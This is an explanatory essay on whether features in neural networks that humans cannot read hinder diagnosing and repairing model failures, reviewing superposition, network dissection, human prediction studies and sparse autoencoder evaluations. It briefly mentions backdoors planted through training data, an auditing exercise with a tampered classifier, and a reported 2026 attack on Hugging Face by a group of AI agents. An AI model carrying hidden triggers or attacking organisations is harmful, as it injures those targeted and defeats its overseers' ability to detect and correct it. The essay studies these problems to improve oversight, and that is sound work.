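# Features in Neural Networks That Humans Cannot Read, and Whether They Block the Diagnosis and Repair of Failures

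## What is a feature that humans cannot read, and why might it matter?

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training produces the rules inside those layers by adjusting a very large number of connection strengths (weights) until the outputs are right often enough. Because nobody writes these rules, the field of interpretability tries to work out afterwards what the layers compute. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of over 300 works, defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises a system's computations "in human-understandable terms". This definition assumes that such terms exist, but networks also respond to unreadable features, which are patterns that people cannot recognise or describe even with the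 evidence in front of them.

Engineers mostly judge a network by its score on a test set, but a network can score well for bad reasons. When it later fails, someone has to find the cause and remove it, which may not be possible if the cause is a pattern that looks like static to humans. Levine (2026) observes in *Math for AI safety* that current safety practice often avoids this problem by relying on the text that models write while they reason, and that the people who investigated the July 2026 attack by a group of AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face relied on such transcripts. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and investigators would then have to examine the network's layers instead.

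### Units, directions and overlap

A hidden layer consists of units, also called neurons. Each unit outputs a number, its activation, for a given input. In image networks, which run the same detector at every position in the picture, a unit outputs a map of numbers instead. To find out what a unit detects, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most or use feature visualisation, which constructs an image to maximise the unit's activation.

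A feature is a pattern in the input that the network detects. Sometimes a single unit represents it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, describes a feature more generally as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer. If a layer has two units, we can draw this on a graph where each unit is an axis, each input is a point, and a feature is an arrow from the origin.

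The more general idea is necessary because many units stand for more than one thing. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate items, so the unit isn't detecting a subtle quality that cats and cars share. Units like this are polysemantic, and they make the connections between layers hard to follow. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

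One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues developed this explanation using small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A layer with a hundred units can have only a hundred directions at right angles to each other, but it can have many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these extra directions to store more features, although the features then interfere somewhat with each other.

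Crosstalk can be calculated for a layer with two units, where feature A lies along the first unit and feature B lies 72 degrees away from A. At strength 1, B adds 0.31 to the first unit and 0.95 to the second (the cosine and sine of 72 degrees). An input that contains only A, at strength 1, gives activations of 1 and 0. Adding B at the same strength changes them to 1.31 and 0.95, so anyone who reads A off its own direction gets 1.31 instead of 1. B alone still gives the first unit an activation of 0.31, so a person browsing the images that most activate that unit would see plenty of A and, lower down the ranking, some puzzling cases of B.

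Accepting these false readings lets a network represent more features than it has units. Two units can hold two features at right angles with no false readings, but they can also hold five features in directions 72 degrees apart, and such pentagons appeared in the toy networks. As long as only one of the five features is present at a time, the next layer can remove the false readings by subtracting 0.31 from each reading and setting anything negative to zero. This shrinks the true reading from 1 to 0.69, but the extra features are worth that loss if they rarely occur together. InceptionV1 seems to make the same tradeoff. One layer has a clean car unit, and the next spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs.

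How well overlapping features can be recovered depends on the decoder. In the most recent survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) consider two features represented in a single dimension. A decoder that can cut off negative values recovers both almost perfectly when the features are rare, while any purely linear decoder misses at least half the variance of each. They therefore say features are in superposition only if their directions overlap and a specified kind of decoder can still recover each one.

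The main tool for undoing the overlap is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent matches one feature, whereas a unit may mix several. Olah said in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that the value of this kind of interpretability for safety will depend on the question of superposition.

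### Four ways to look like nonsense

Suppose an engineer looks at the images that most activate a unit and sees nothing they have in common. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023), a philosopher's review, distinguishes two explanations: the network has failed to represent anything, or it represents something that people cannot comprehend. That distinction is too coarse for someone who has to fix the network, because at least four situations can leave the engineer unable to see a common feature.

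A feature that humans cannot read may be a real, consistent pattern that they cannot perceive. The usual candidates come from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered very slightly to make a network get them wrong. The alteration to an image looks like confetti when amplified enough to see, yet it reliably changes the network's answer. Räz leaves open whether adversarial examples are predictively useful patterns or mere artefacts.

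Or the unit may be a mixture, like the one for cats and cars, in which each feature is readable but the combination is not. Superposition can cause this, but it is not the only cause. Shi and colleagues point out that features at right angles, which don't overlap at all, also look mixed when their directions don't line up with the units. This can happen in a layer that isn't overcrowded, because the engineer is looking along the wrong axes.

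A pattern can also be meaningful only to people with the right knowledge. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* cites work by McGrath and colleagues that found human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing itself. A direction that tracks one of those concepts might be obvious to a strong player but meaningless to most volunteers in a rating study. Other patterns are easy to recognise but have no name. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A study that asks for written descriptions may count a unit that detects such a pattern as unreadable because people lack the words to describe it.

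Finally, there may be no consistent pattern, and the nonsense may come from the tool. Feature visualisation depends on choices about how to constrain the image, and Räz warns that these choices can introduce artefacts. Automatic labelling methods that match units against a fixed list of concepts cannot find a concept that is missing from the list. A good score on a standard evaluation also does not show that a latent matches anything the network learned. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several such evaluations.

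The remedy depends on which of these an engineer is facing. A mixture needs a better way to take the layer apart, a specialist's pattern needs a different observer, and an artefact needs a different tool. Only a pattern beyond perception raises the question of whether people can work with something they may never be able to read. A raw count of unreadable units includes all four kinds, so it gives at most an upper bound on the number of patterns beyond perception. Telling the kinds apart takes experiments as well as inspection, because a real pattern should keep affecting the network's output on new inputs and should still appear when a different tool is used.

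### From noticing a failure to fixing it

Two questions remain. How common are unreadable features, after accounting for mixtures, missing expertise and faulty tools? And can an engineer who has located the units or latents behind a failure diagnose and repair it without knowing what they detect?

Fixing a failure takes four steps: noticing it, locating its cause inside the network, describing the cause, and changing the model. An unreadable feature blocks the third step. Whether it also blocks diagnosis and repair depends on how much the other three steps rely on a description.

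Noticing a failure mostly does not require readable features, because one can compare the output with the right answer. The exception is a failure that no available test input sets off. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, stressed this case in a 2023 interview with Filan, who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP. His example was the Trojan, or backdoor, a hidden trigger planted through the training data that makes a model misbehave only when the trigger appears. Without a failing input there is nothing to trace, and a unit whose meaning somebody can read may be the only warning. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes an exercise based on this problem. One researcher tampers with a network so that, for example, pictures containing both a dog and a cat are labelled as rifles. A second researcher, who has interpretability tools but no error cases,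 must then describe exactly what the first one did, which requires finding a description that a person can understand.

Locating the units behind a behaviour seems to depend less on being able to describe them. The basic method is ablation, which means setting a unit to zero (or to its average) and seeing what changes. If a unit detects dogs and little else does, ablating it should reduce performance on dogs, whether or not anyone has guessed what the unit detects. Räuker and colleagues caution that the effect of disturbing one unit can vary with the context and with the other units disturbed at the same time. A good description does not locate anything by itself. Shi and colleagues note that the network need not use a feature that people can describe well, and that claims about causes need an intervention and a measured change in behaviour.

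People can reasonably disagree about whether changing a model requires understanding its features. An engineer can set a unit to zero without knowing what it detects, but may need that knowledge to decide whether to do so. Suppose a unit in a network that reads chest X-rays pushes the answer towards pneumonia, and nobody can tell what it responds to. It could be a faint sign of disease that radiologists overlook, in which case the unit should be kept, or a quirk of one hospital's scanner, in which case it should be removed. Checking whether the unit still helps on X-rays from other hospitals might settle the question, but somebody has to think of that check, and a person who knew what the unit detected would think of it sooner. Removing a unit that causes errors on some inputs may also make the model worse on others, and an engineer who cannot guess which others has to test widely enough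 to find out.

### Where the argument started

Casper argues that some useful features are unreadable to humans, and that this counts against any approach to interpretability that relies on human intuition. His main evidence is a set of 2019 experiments in which networks learned to classify ordinary images from training pictures whose labels looked wrong to people. He concluded that people "just might not be able to pick up on everything useful" that models detect, and that requiring networks to be understandable to people might reduce performance somewhat.

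Filan replied with an analogy from mathematics. A pattern among numbers can look random until someone proves a theorem that explains it, using only steps that a person can follow. The pattern looks just as strange as before, but now it makes sense. Perhaps the odd behaviour of networks also has an explanation made of intuitive facts.

Casper largely accepted this. By a human-centric approach he had meant people looking at something and easily putting it into words. He granted that one could relax this by changing the primitives, the basic items used in an explanation. Particular adversarial perturbations could be primitives, even if each alone "just kind of looks like glitter". He expected working this way to take a lot of automation.

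The two positions end up fairly close, though Filan's analogy doesn't guarantee that every feature can be explained. Mathematicians know that a pattern has a short explanation once they have the proof, but a regularity in a million photographs may have none. Casper's concession bears more directly on repair. An engineer could call a patch of glitter "pattern 17", record that adding it changes the network's output from dog to cat, and find the units that carry it. That label would be enough to locate a cause and change it, but not to tell where else pattern 17 appears or whether the network is wrong to use it.

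Chris Olah, who studied image networks at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, has argued both sides of how strange these features are. In 2018 Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wrote that networks may learn abstractions that seem alien to people and that natural language could not describe at all. They thought words lost detail even for familiar features, because their network had several floppy-ear detectors that differed slightly in droopiness, length and surroundings. They suggested representing a unit with a typical image instead of a phrase.

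Two years later Olah and colleagues were more hopeful. After studying individual units for thousands of hours, they believed that the typical unit, or failing that some other direction in the layer, is understandable, including some that had seemed inscrutable at first. Their best example is a family of initially confusing units that turned out to respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth, blurry texture on the other, which is a sensible way to find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. Nobody had thought to look for such a detector, but it is simple once explained, which is the sort of outcome Filan had in mind.

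These findings may not generalise, because both essays draw mainly on one network, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which the team said in 2018 it had chosen because its units seemed unusually meaningful. The 2020 essay describes its claims as speculative and polysemantic units as a major remaining obstacle. Hubinger's post, which he presents as his own interpretation of Olah's views, includes a guess that would fit both statements. It suggests that concepts get crisper as networks improve, up to about human level, then stay crisp but become "quite alien". If the guess is right, success in interpreting a mid-2010s image classifier is weak evidence that humans can interpret models that outperform them.

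## How many individual neurons can people make sense of?

Olah's team formed its view of the typical unit by inspecting units one at a time. Other researchers have instead tried to count the readable units, and their results range from about three quarters of the units in one layer of an image classifier to fewer than one in a hundred in a language model. The studies used different tests as well as different networks, and a unit that passes one test may well fail another.

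### Checking units against a list of concepts

One way to count interpretable units is to compare each unit with a list of concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this for image networks in *Network Dissection*. They merged several collections of labelled images into one, called Broden, whose labels show where each of 1,197 concepts appears, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. They ran every image through the network and recorded each unit's activation map. For each unit, they kept the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% across all positions in all images. If a unit detects dogs, those regions should fall mostly on dogs.

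The score for a unit k and a concept c is the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here M_k(x) is the region of image x where unit k is most active, L_c(x) is the region labeled as concept c, the bars stand for area in pixels, and both sums run over the images. The numerator is the area the two regions share, and the denominator is the area that at least one of them covers. The score ranges from 0 for regions that never overlap to 1 for identical regions. Bau and colleagues labeled each unit with its best-scoring concept and counted the unit as a detector if the score was above 0.04.

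That cut-off is low, since two regions of equal area reach 0.04 when only about 8% of each overlaps the other. But good detectors can also get low scores, because the unit's own region covers only 0.5% of the total area. If a concept covers 10% of the total area, a unit whose region falls entirely inside it would still score only 0.05.

For example, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) updated the method and applied it to VGG-16, a classifier trained to recognise types of scene. One unit matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09, but its peak activation alone separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy on a different set of images, where guessing would give 50%. Even the units that Bau, Zhou and colleagues display on the *Network Dissection* website, which are presumably among the clearest, score only between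 0.058 and 0.293. A different cut-off would change the number of detectors, though the 2017 paper reports that the ranking of networks stays about the same.

The 2017 paper mostly counts distinct concepts per layer, not units. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* gives the share of units that matched a concept in one case, the last convolutional layer of a VGG network trained to classify objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Of its 512 units, 319 (62%) matched a concept and 193 did not. Of the 319, 91 had the label "dog". ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so many of these units probably respond to something narrower than their label. The 2020 update used 1,825 concepts and a looser activation threshold (the top 1%), and found 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours among the 512 units in the same layer of the scene classifier.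 Several units can share a concept, so the number of matched units can't be worked out from these 93 concepts.

A unit that matches no concept on the list may still be readable, since the list may lack the right concept. To see how much this matters, Bau and colleagues compared their labels with human judgement on a version of AlexNet, an older classifier, that had learned to recognise scenes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. Three people looked at the image patches that most activated a unit, and each wrote a short phrase. Raters then judged the most common phrase, or the most confident one if the three disagreed, and the unit counted as interpretable if they accepted the phrase as valid. For interpretable units, raters also judged whether the automatic label fitted most of the patches, without knowing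 whether a person or the program had produced it.

| AlexNet layer | Units | Units with an accepted human description | Share of the layer | Automatic labels accepted, among described units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 59% | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 49% | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 64% | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 67% | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 76% | 71% |

Across the five layers, people could describe 882 of 1,376 units, or 64%. In the first layer they could describe 59% of units, while automatic labelling covered fewer than a quarter because Broden has too few colours and textures to match what the units detect. The human figures are generous, because raters saw only the patches that activated each unit most. A second group of raters rejected between 9% and 24% of the human descriptions, depending on the layer.

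The count also depends on the choice of axes. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of those units, which rotates the axes without losing any information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Zhou and colleagues found that rotating a layer barely affected accuracy, which was 51.7% after they retrained the layers above it, compared with 51.9% when they retrained on the original axes. A layer can therefore look mostly unreadable unit by unit and still hold readable features along other directions.

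Ordinary training choices can have a similar effect. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each layer's activations during training, sharply reduced the number of matched concepts in AlexNet but left its accuracy about the same. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the axes rotate more easily during training. If so, some of the differences in these counts between networks come from how engineers trained them, and are weak evidence of whether the networks rely on patterns that people can't perceive.

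Unmatched units may also matter less to the network. In the VGG-16 scene classifier, Bau and colleagues found that the units with the closest matches tended to be important for recognising many types of scene. Units important for only one type, or for none, matched less well. This is only partly reassuring for someone repairing a model, because a failure that affects a single class could depend on these less well matched units.

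### Asking people to predict a unit's response

A test can ask people to predict what a unit will do, which requires neither a list nor a description. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed each participant nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. The participant had to pick which of two new images activates the unit more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Someone could pass this test for a unit that detects light shimmering on water without having a name for the pattern.

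The study covered 767 units in nine vision models, about 84 per model. The researchers chose each unit by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that large late layers wouldn't dominate the sample. More than 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave over 130,000 responses. About 76,000 of these passed every quality check, including practice trials and some deliberately obvious questions. Thirty people judged each unit.

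When the examples were real photographs, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, with little difference between models. They did worse for every model when the examples were synthetic images from feature visualisation. The 80% is the average rate of correct answers, not the share of units that people understood. If participants always either knew the answer or guessed, they would have known it in 60% of trials and guessed correctly in another 20%. Accuracy also varied considerably between units in the same model.

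Those scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were the ones in ImageNet that activate the unit most and least. For two of the models, the researchers kept the same examples but repeated the test with less extreme new images, from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations. Performance dropped steeply even at the 99th percentile, where an image still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of images do, and with synthetic examples it fell close to chance. Units that were easy in the first version didn't reliably stay easy in the harder ones.

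This drop could mean that people had picked up only a rough cue, such as a colour, that is enough to separate the extremes, or that the less extreme images contain a different feature from the examples. Zimmermann and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, because the units' activations formed a single smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top. That doesn't fully rule it out, because when features overlap, as in the two-unit example earlier, a second feature can produce weaker activations that blend into the tail of the first feature's distribution. In either case, the examples people usually look at are a poor guide to most of what a unit does, and the next layer receives both moderate and extreme activations.

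Bigger models were no easier to understand. The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. None had units that were easier to predict than GoogLeNet's, and those in the newest designs were slightly harder to predict. More accurate models weren't easier to understand either, and with synthetic examples they tended to be harder. These results count somewhat against the guess in Hubinger's post that concepts get clearer as networks approach human level. The guess could still hold for directions that don't line up with units, which the experiment wasn't designed to test. The experiment also left out the largest vision model of the time, because its weights were not public.

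GoogLeNet may have done well with synthetic images partly because researchers developed feature visualisation mainly on that network, and many of the method's settings suit it. The only other model that stood out with synthetic images was a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, which teaches a network to resist tiny deliberate changes to its input. Even for that model, photographs were much more helpful than synthetic images.

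Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could build an automatic substitute. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) replaced the participant with a program that uses the layers of another image network to measure how similar two images look. The program compares each of the two new images with the nine that strongly activate the unit, and picks the new image with the closest match.

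The program's choices agreed moderately well with people's for the early layers of ResNet-50, and less well for later ones. The best result was 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes sense if early units respond to colours and textures that a similarity measure can capture, while later units respond to things that look different in each photograph. A unit that detects musical instruments might be obvious to a person and still score badly, because a drum doesn't look much like a violin.

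Klindt and colleagues also used a simpler index, the average similarity among the five images that most activate a unit, because the program's accuracy on the choice task was often close to its maximum. They applied the index to an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on small images, and compared its 256 units with 256 directions found by grouping similar activation patterns. The directions scored higher on average, and they kept their advantage when the choice task was made harder. As with the rotation experiment, this suggests that some of what looks unreadable in a single unit is a mixture. But a group of images can score high on the index without being one that people could describe, so they limited most of their analysis to early layers, where the index agreed best with human judgement.

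### Scoring written descriptions in a language model

People can take in nine pictures at a glance, but they can't practically read hundreds of text excerpts for each of several hundred thousand neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, to read excerpts and explain the neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019.

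The procedure has three steps. First, according to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), an explainer model receives some text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes one such description: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Second, GPT-4 uses only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text. Third, a program calculates the explanation score, which is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The score is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

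The team did this for all 307,200 neurons. According to OpenAI's post of the same title, over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI took to mean that each accounts for most of what its neuron does when it is most active. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700. Both figures are well under 1% of the neurons. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting".

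A low score doesn't prove that a neuron is unreadable, so these results don't show that more than 99% of the neurons are. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those people wrote, so some low scores are due to poor descriptions. Scores rose when OpenAI had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its descriptions, and average scores also rose when a more capable model wrote them. GPT-4 also makes the predictions, so a correct description can score badly if GPT-4 applies it poorly.

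Polysemantic neurons are also hard to describe in one short phrase. If a neuron responds to both legal terms and the names of birds, a description that mentions only legal terms will miss its activations on bird names, and one vague enough to cover both will predict activations on a lot of other text. OpenAI listed this among the method's limits, along with the possibility that a neuron represents a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. A low score could result from either problem.

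A neuron's role may also be clearer from its effect on the output than from the text that activates it. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on full stops. It might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might count sentences. The method uses only the input, so it would give the same description in either case. Relying on the input can also make a neuron look meaningless if the tokens that activate it have little in common except what should come next.

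These figures are also three years old and can't be carried over to current models. OpenAI found that scores rose with better explainer models but fell when the models being explained were larger. Both kinds of model have changed a great deal since 2023, and these changes push the count in opposite directions.

### Why a high score can mislead

Even the thousand or more neurons with high scores are less well understood than they seem. Huang and colleagues note that each score came from just ten text excerpts, five that contained the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. In their example, a neuron activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score.

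To see how common such errors are, they sampled 300 of the neurons that scored at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that did activate the neuron and checked whether these fitted the description. On average, the neurons activated on only 64% of the phrases that should have activated them, and only 50% of the phrases that did activate them fitted the description. A neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Within this group, neurons with higher explanation scores didn't do better on these tests (the correlation was −0.1).

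The test may be somewhat too strict because it counts any activation above zero, so a description could be accurate for strong activations and still fail. But in the human tests on image networks, people also had difficulty just below the strongest activations. In both cases, people or programs described the strongest activations and were much less able to predict the rest.

For an engineer, it matters more whether the neuron affects the model's behaviour as its description suggests. Huang and colleagues tested this by swapping activations between inputs. Given "The year after 2000 is", the model should continue with 2001. If a neuron encodes the year, replacing its activation with its value from a prompt that mentions 2010 should change the answer to 2011. They found little or no effect in such tests, even for the neurons with the most confident descriptions.

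The neurons may still be relevant despite this result, because several neurons in a layer often have similar descriptions, and changing one may do little if the others still carry the original year. Combining neurons helped predict which phrases fit a description. A weighted combination of the 16 neurons with the most similar descriptions scored 0.73 on a measure that combines both kinds of error, compared with 0.60 for a single neuron weighted in the same way. But 16 random neurons from the same layer scored 0.69, so most of the improvement didn't depend on choosing neurons by their descriptions.

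## Do sparse features leave less that is unreadable?

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the activations alone, rather than by grouping neurons by their descriptions. People or language models then try to describe the resulting latents, which seem easier to read than neurons. But when three experts sorted all the latents of one autoencoder in 2026, they classed only about half as well explained. It isn't clear whether the rest reflect something in the model or a fault in the autoencoder.

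### Learning a dictionary of directions

Take one layer of a language model at one token, and write its d activations as a list h. An autoencoder with F latents, where F is usually several times d or more, turns h into latent activations z and then rebuilds it as ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, in the first line, measures how far h points along each of F learned directions and adds an offset. The function σ then removes most of the results, either by setting negative values to zero or, in the TopK version, by keeping only the k largest. The decoder, in the second line, multiplies each latent's activation by that latent's own direction (a column of W_dec) and adds up the results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the loss that training reduces as

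L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α R(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. R(z) penalizes latent activity, and α sets the weight of this penalty. In the basic version, R(z) is the sum of the latents' activations. TopK autoencoders don't need the penalty, because k already limits how many latents are active.

The two-unit layer from earlier shows why this should separate mixed features. An input that contained only feature B, at strength 1, gave activations of 0.31 and 0.95. A dictionary whose directions are the two units needs both latents to rebuild this input, with activations that add up to 1.26. A dictionary with a direction along B needs only one latent, at strength 1. Both rebuild the input exactly, but the second has the lower penalty. The encoder can also remove false readings as the next layer did in that example, and then scale the weakened true reading back up to 1.

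The loss does not measure whether a person can read a latent, and the pressure to use few latents can also distort them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes one such problem, which Chanin and colleagues identified and named feature absorption. Text about algebra is also about maths, but training can reduce the number of active latents on such text by making the algebra latent carry both meanings while the maths latent stays at zero. Someone who browses the excerpts that activate the maths latent will see only maths, with no sign that algebra is missing.

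### Rating latents with and without descriptions

Early studies mostly rated written descriptions of latents. Bricken and colleagues (2023) had people compare a description with the excerpts that activated the latent. According to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), studies that relied on manual inspection typically covered around a hundred latents. Templeton and colleagues (2024) and Paulo and colleagues (2024) had language models do the rating so that they could cover far more. In Paulo and colleagues' method, a model reads the description and predicts whether a new excerpt would activate the latent. The early results were encouraging, especially for the strongest activations, but both 2024 teams found weak activations the hardest to interpret, much as Zimmermann and colleagues had found for image networks.

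As with neurons, a low score may only reflect a poor description. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore removed the description. They showed a rater five short excerpts, four that activated a latent and one that did not, and asked for the odd one out. They highlighted the activating tokens in the four excerpts and random tokens in the fifth. The four activating excerpts in each set came from the same tenth of the latent's range of activation strengths, and the test covered weak activations as well as strong ones.

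Paulo and Belrose did the human rating themselves, on 56 latents from SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They found the odd one out 65% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Corrected for lucky guesses as before, 65% accuracy corresponds to seeing the pattern in 56% of trials. For the excerpts with the strongest activations, accuracy was 78%, which corresponds to about 72% of trials, compared with 60% for the image units that Zimmermann and colleagues tested at the extremes of their range. The latents have a modest advantage, some of which may come from using two interpretability researchers as raters instead of paid members of the public.

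A variant of the test suggests that many latents still don't stand for one thing. This time all five excerpts activated the latent, but one came from a different range of activation strengths. If a latent only detected whether one pattern was present, the five excerpts should look alike. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, found the odd one out 51% of the time when four excerpts came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest. With four weak excerpts and one strong one, its accuracy fell to around 13%, worse than guessing. A feature that comes in degrees, such as how angry a sentence is, could explain the first result, but it should make both versions of the task about equally easy. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents cannot be simple detectors of a single pattern.

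Paulo and Belrose also compared their own scores on the original task with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5. The two sets of scores agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.85), and people mostly did better than the model. If many latents followed consistent patterns that were too convoluted for people, a language model might beat people on some of them, but they saw no sign of this. The check covers only 56 latents, and a pattern could be too obscure for both people and the model.

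### Sorting 16,384 latents

Kim and colleagues built a tool for judging every latent of an autoencoder when there are too many to inspect one at a time. An expert judges a small number of latents, and a classifier extends those judgements to the others. They tried it on layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, using an existing autoencoder that represents the layer's 3,584 activations with 16,384 latents. For each latent, the tool shows 20 excerpts from across the range of activation strengths, along with descriptions by three language models. Each description has three automatic scores for how well it separates text that activates the latent from text that doesn't.

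Three researchers with one to three years' experience in interpretability used the tool separately. They began with pairs of latents that had similar directions and looked for pairs that divided one concept arbitrarily. For example, one latent activated on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own latent. Both latents had accurate descriptions, so the fault was visible only when somebody compared them.

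The experts then judged whether the descriptions of each remaining latent matched its excerpts. If the descriptions didn't match, the expert had to say why. They could have missed a pattern in the spelling or in the context, such as a shared topic or tone, or the excerpts could have had no coherent pattern. The table shows how many latents ended up in each category and, in brackets, how many of those the expert had placed there by hand.

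| Final category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| No coherent pattern | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
| Descriptions missed a spelling pattern | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Descriptions missed the context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Arbitrary split of one concept | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |
| Total | 16,384 (88) | 16,384 (85) | 16,384 (106) |

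Between 45% and 51% of the latents were judged well explained, and between 43% and 46% were judged to have no coherent pattern. These figures are hard to compare with those for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, of which well under 1% had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, because the tests were very different. The neuron score required GPT-4 to predict the activation on every token. Here, an expert, or a classifier imitating one, only had to accept that a description fitted the excerpts.

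The bracketed numbers matter more than the totals. In about two hours, each expert gave a final category to 85 to 106 latents, well under 1% of the total, and the classifier categorized the rest. When judging single latents, the classifier used 11 summary numbers for each one, such as the automatic scores, how far the three descriptions agreed and how the latent's activations were distributed. It didn't read the excerpts or the descriptions. The totals therefore depend heavily on automatic scoring. The similarity between the three columns is also weaker support than it looks, because all three classifiers used the same summary numbers.

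Kim and colleagues measured the quality of the labels against a reference set of the 233 latents that at least one expert had categorised by hand. One of the team labelled these again after reading suggestions from the language model Claude Opus 4.8, without seeing the experts' answers. They scored each expert and classifier by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the five categories. A category's F1 score combines the share of latents assigned to it that were correct with the share of its true members that the expert or classifier found. Macro-F1 reaches 1 only if every label is right.

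The three experts' full sets of labels scored 0.40, 0.37 and 0.41. A simple rule that used only the automatic scores got 0.36, so two hours of expert time added little. The labels that experts gave by hand scored between 0.60 and 0.65, while the classifier's labels scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The classifier's low scores may exaggerate the problem, because the tool was designed to steer experts towards ambiguous latents and the reference set contains only latents that some expert inspected. The classifier may do better on the other 16,000 or so, but nobody checked. One expert suggested reviewing a random sample of the automatic labels, which would have helped to find out.

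Kim and colleagues accept that the labels are unreliable for individual latents but think they are good enough to identify the most common kind of failure, since incoherent latents were the most common in all three experts' results. Some of their other results make the size of that category doubtful. The experts disagreed mainly about how strict to be in separating "well explained" from "no coherent pattern", and that boundary determines the headline shares. On the reference set, each expert's labels recovered 67% to 87% of the incoherent latents but only 55% to 75% of the well-explained ones, so mistakes may have inflated the incoherent share.

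Leaving out the arbitrary splits, the experts found no coherent pattern in 26% to 29% of the latents they categorised by hand, compared with 43% to 46% after the classifier had labelled the rest. Neither range is a sound estimate for the whole autoencoder, because the tool chose which latents the experts saw. The tool also automatically marked latents with low average scores as badly explained. Kim and colleagues chose the default cut-off partly because it divided the latents roughly evenly, which makes a result close to half and half less surprising.

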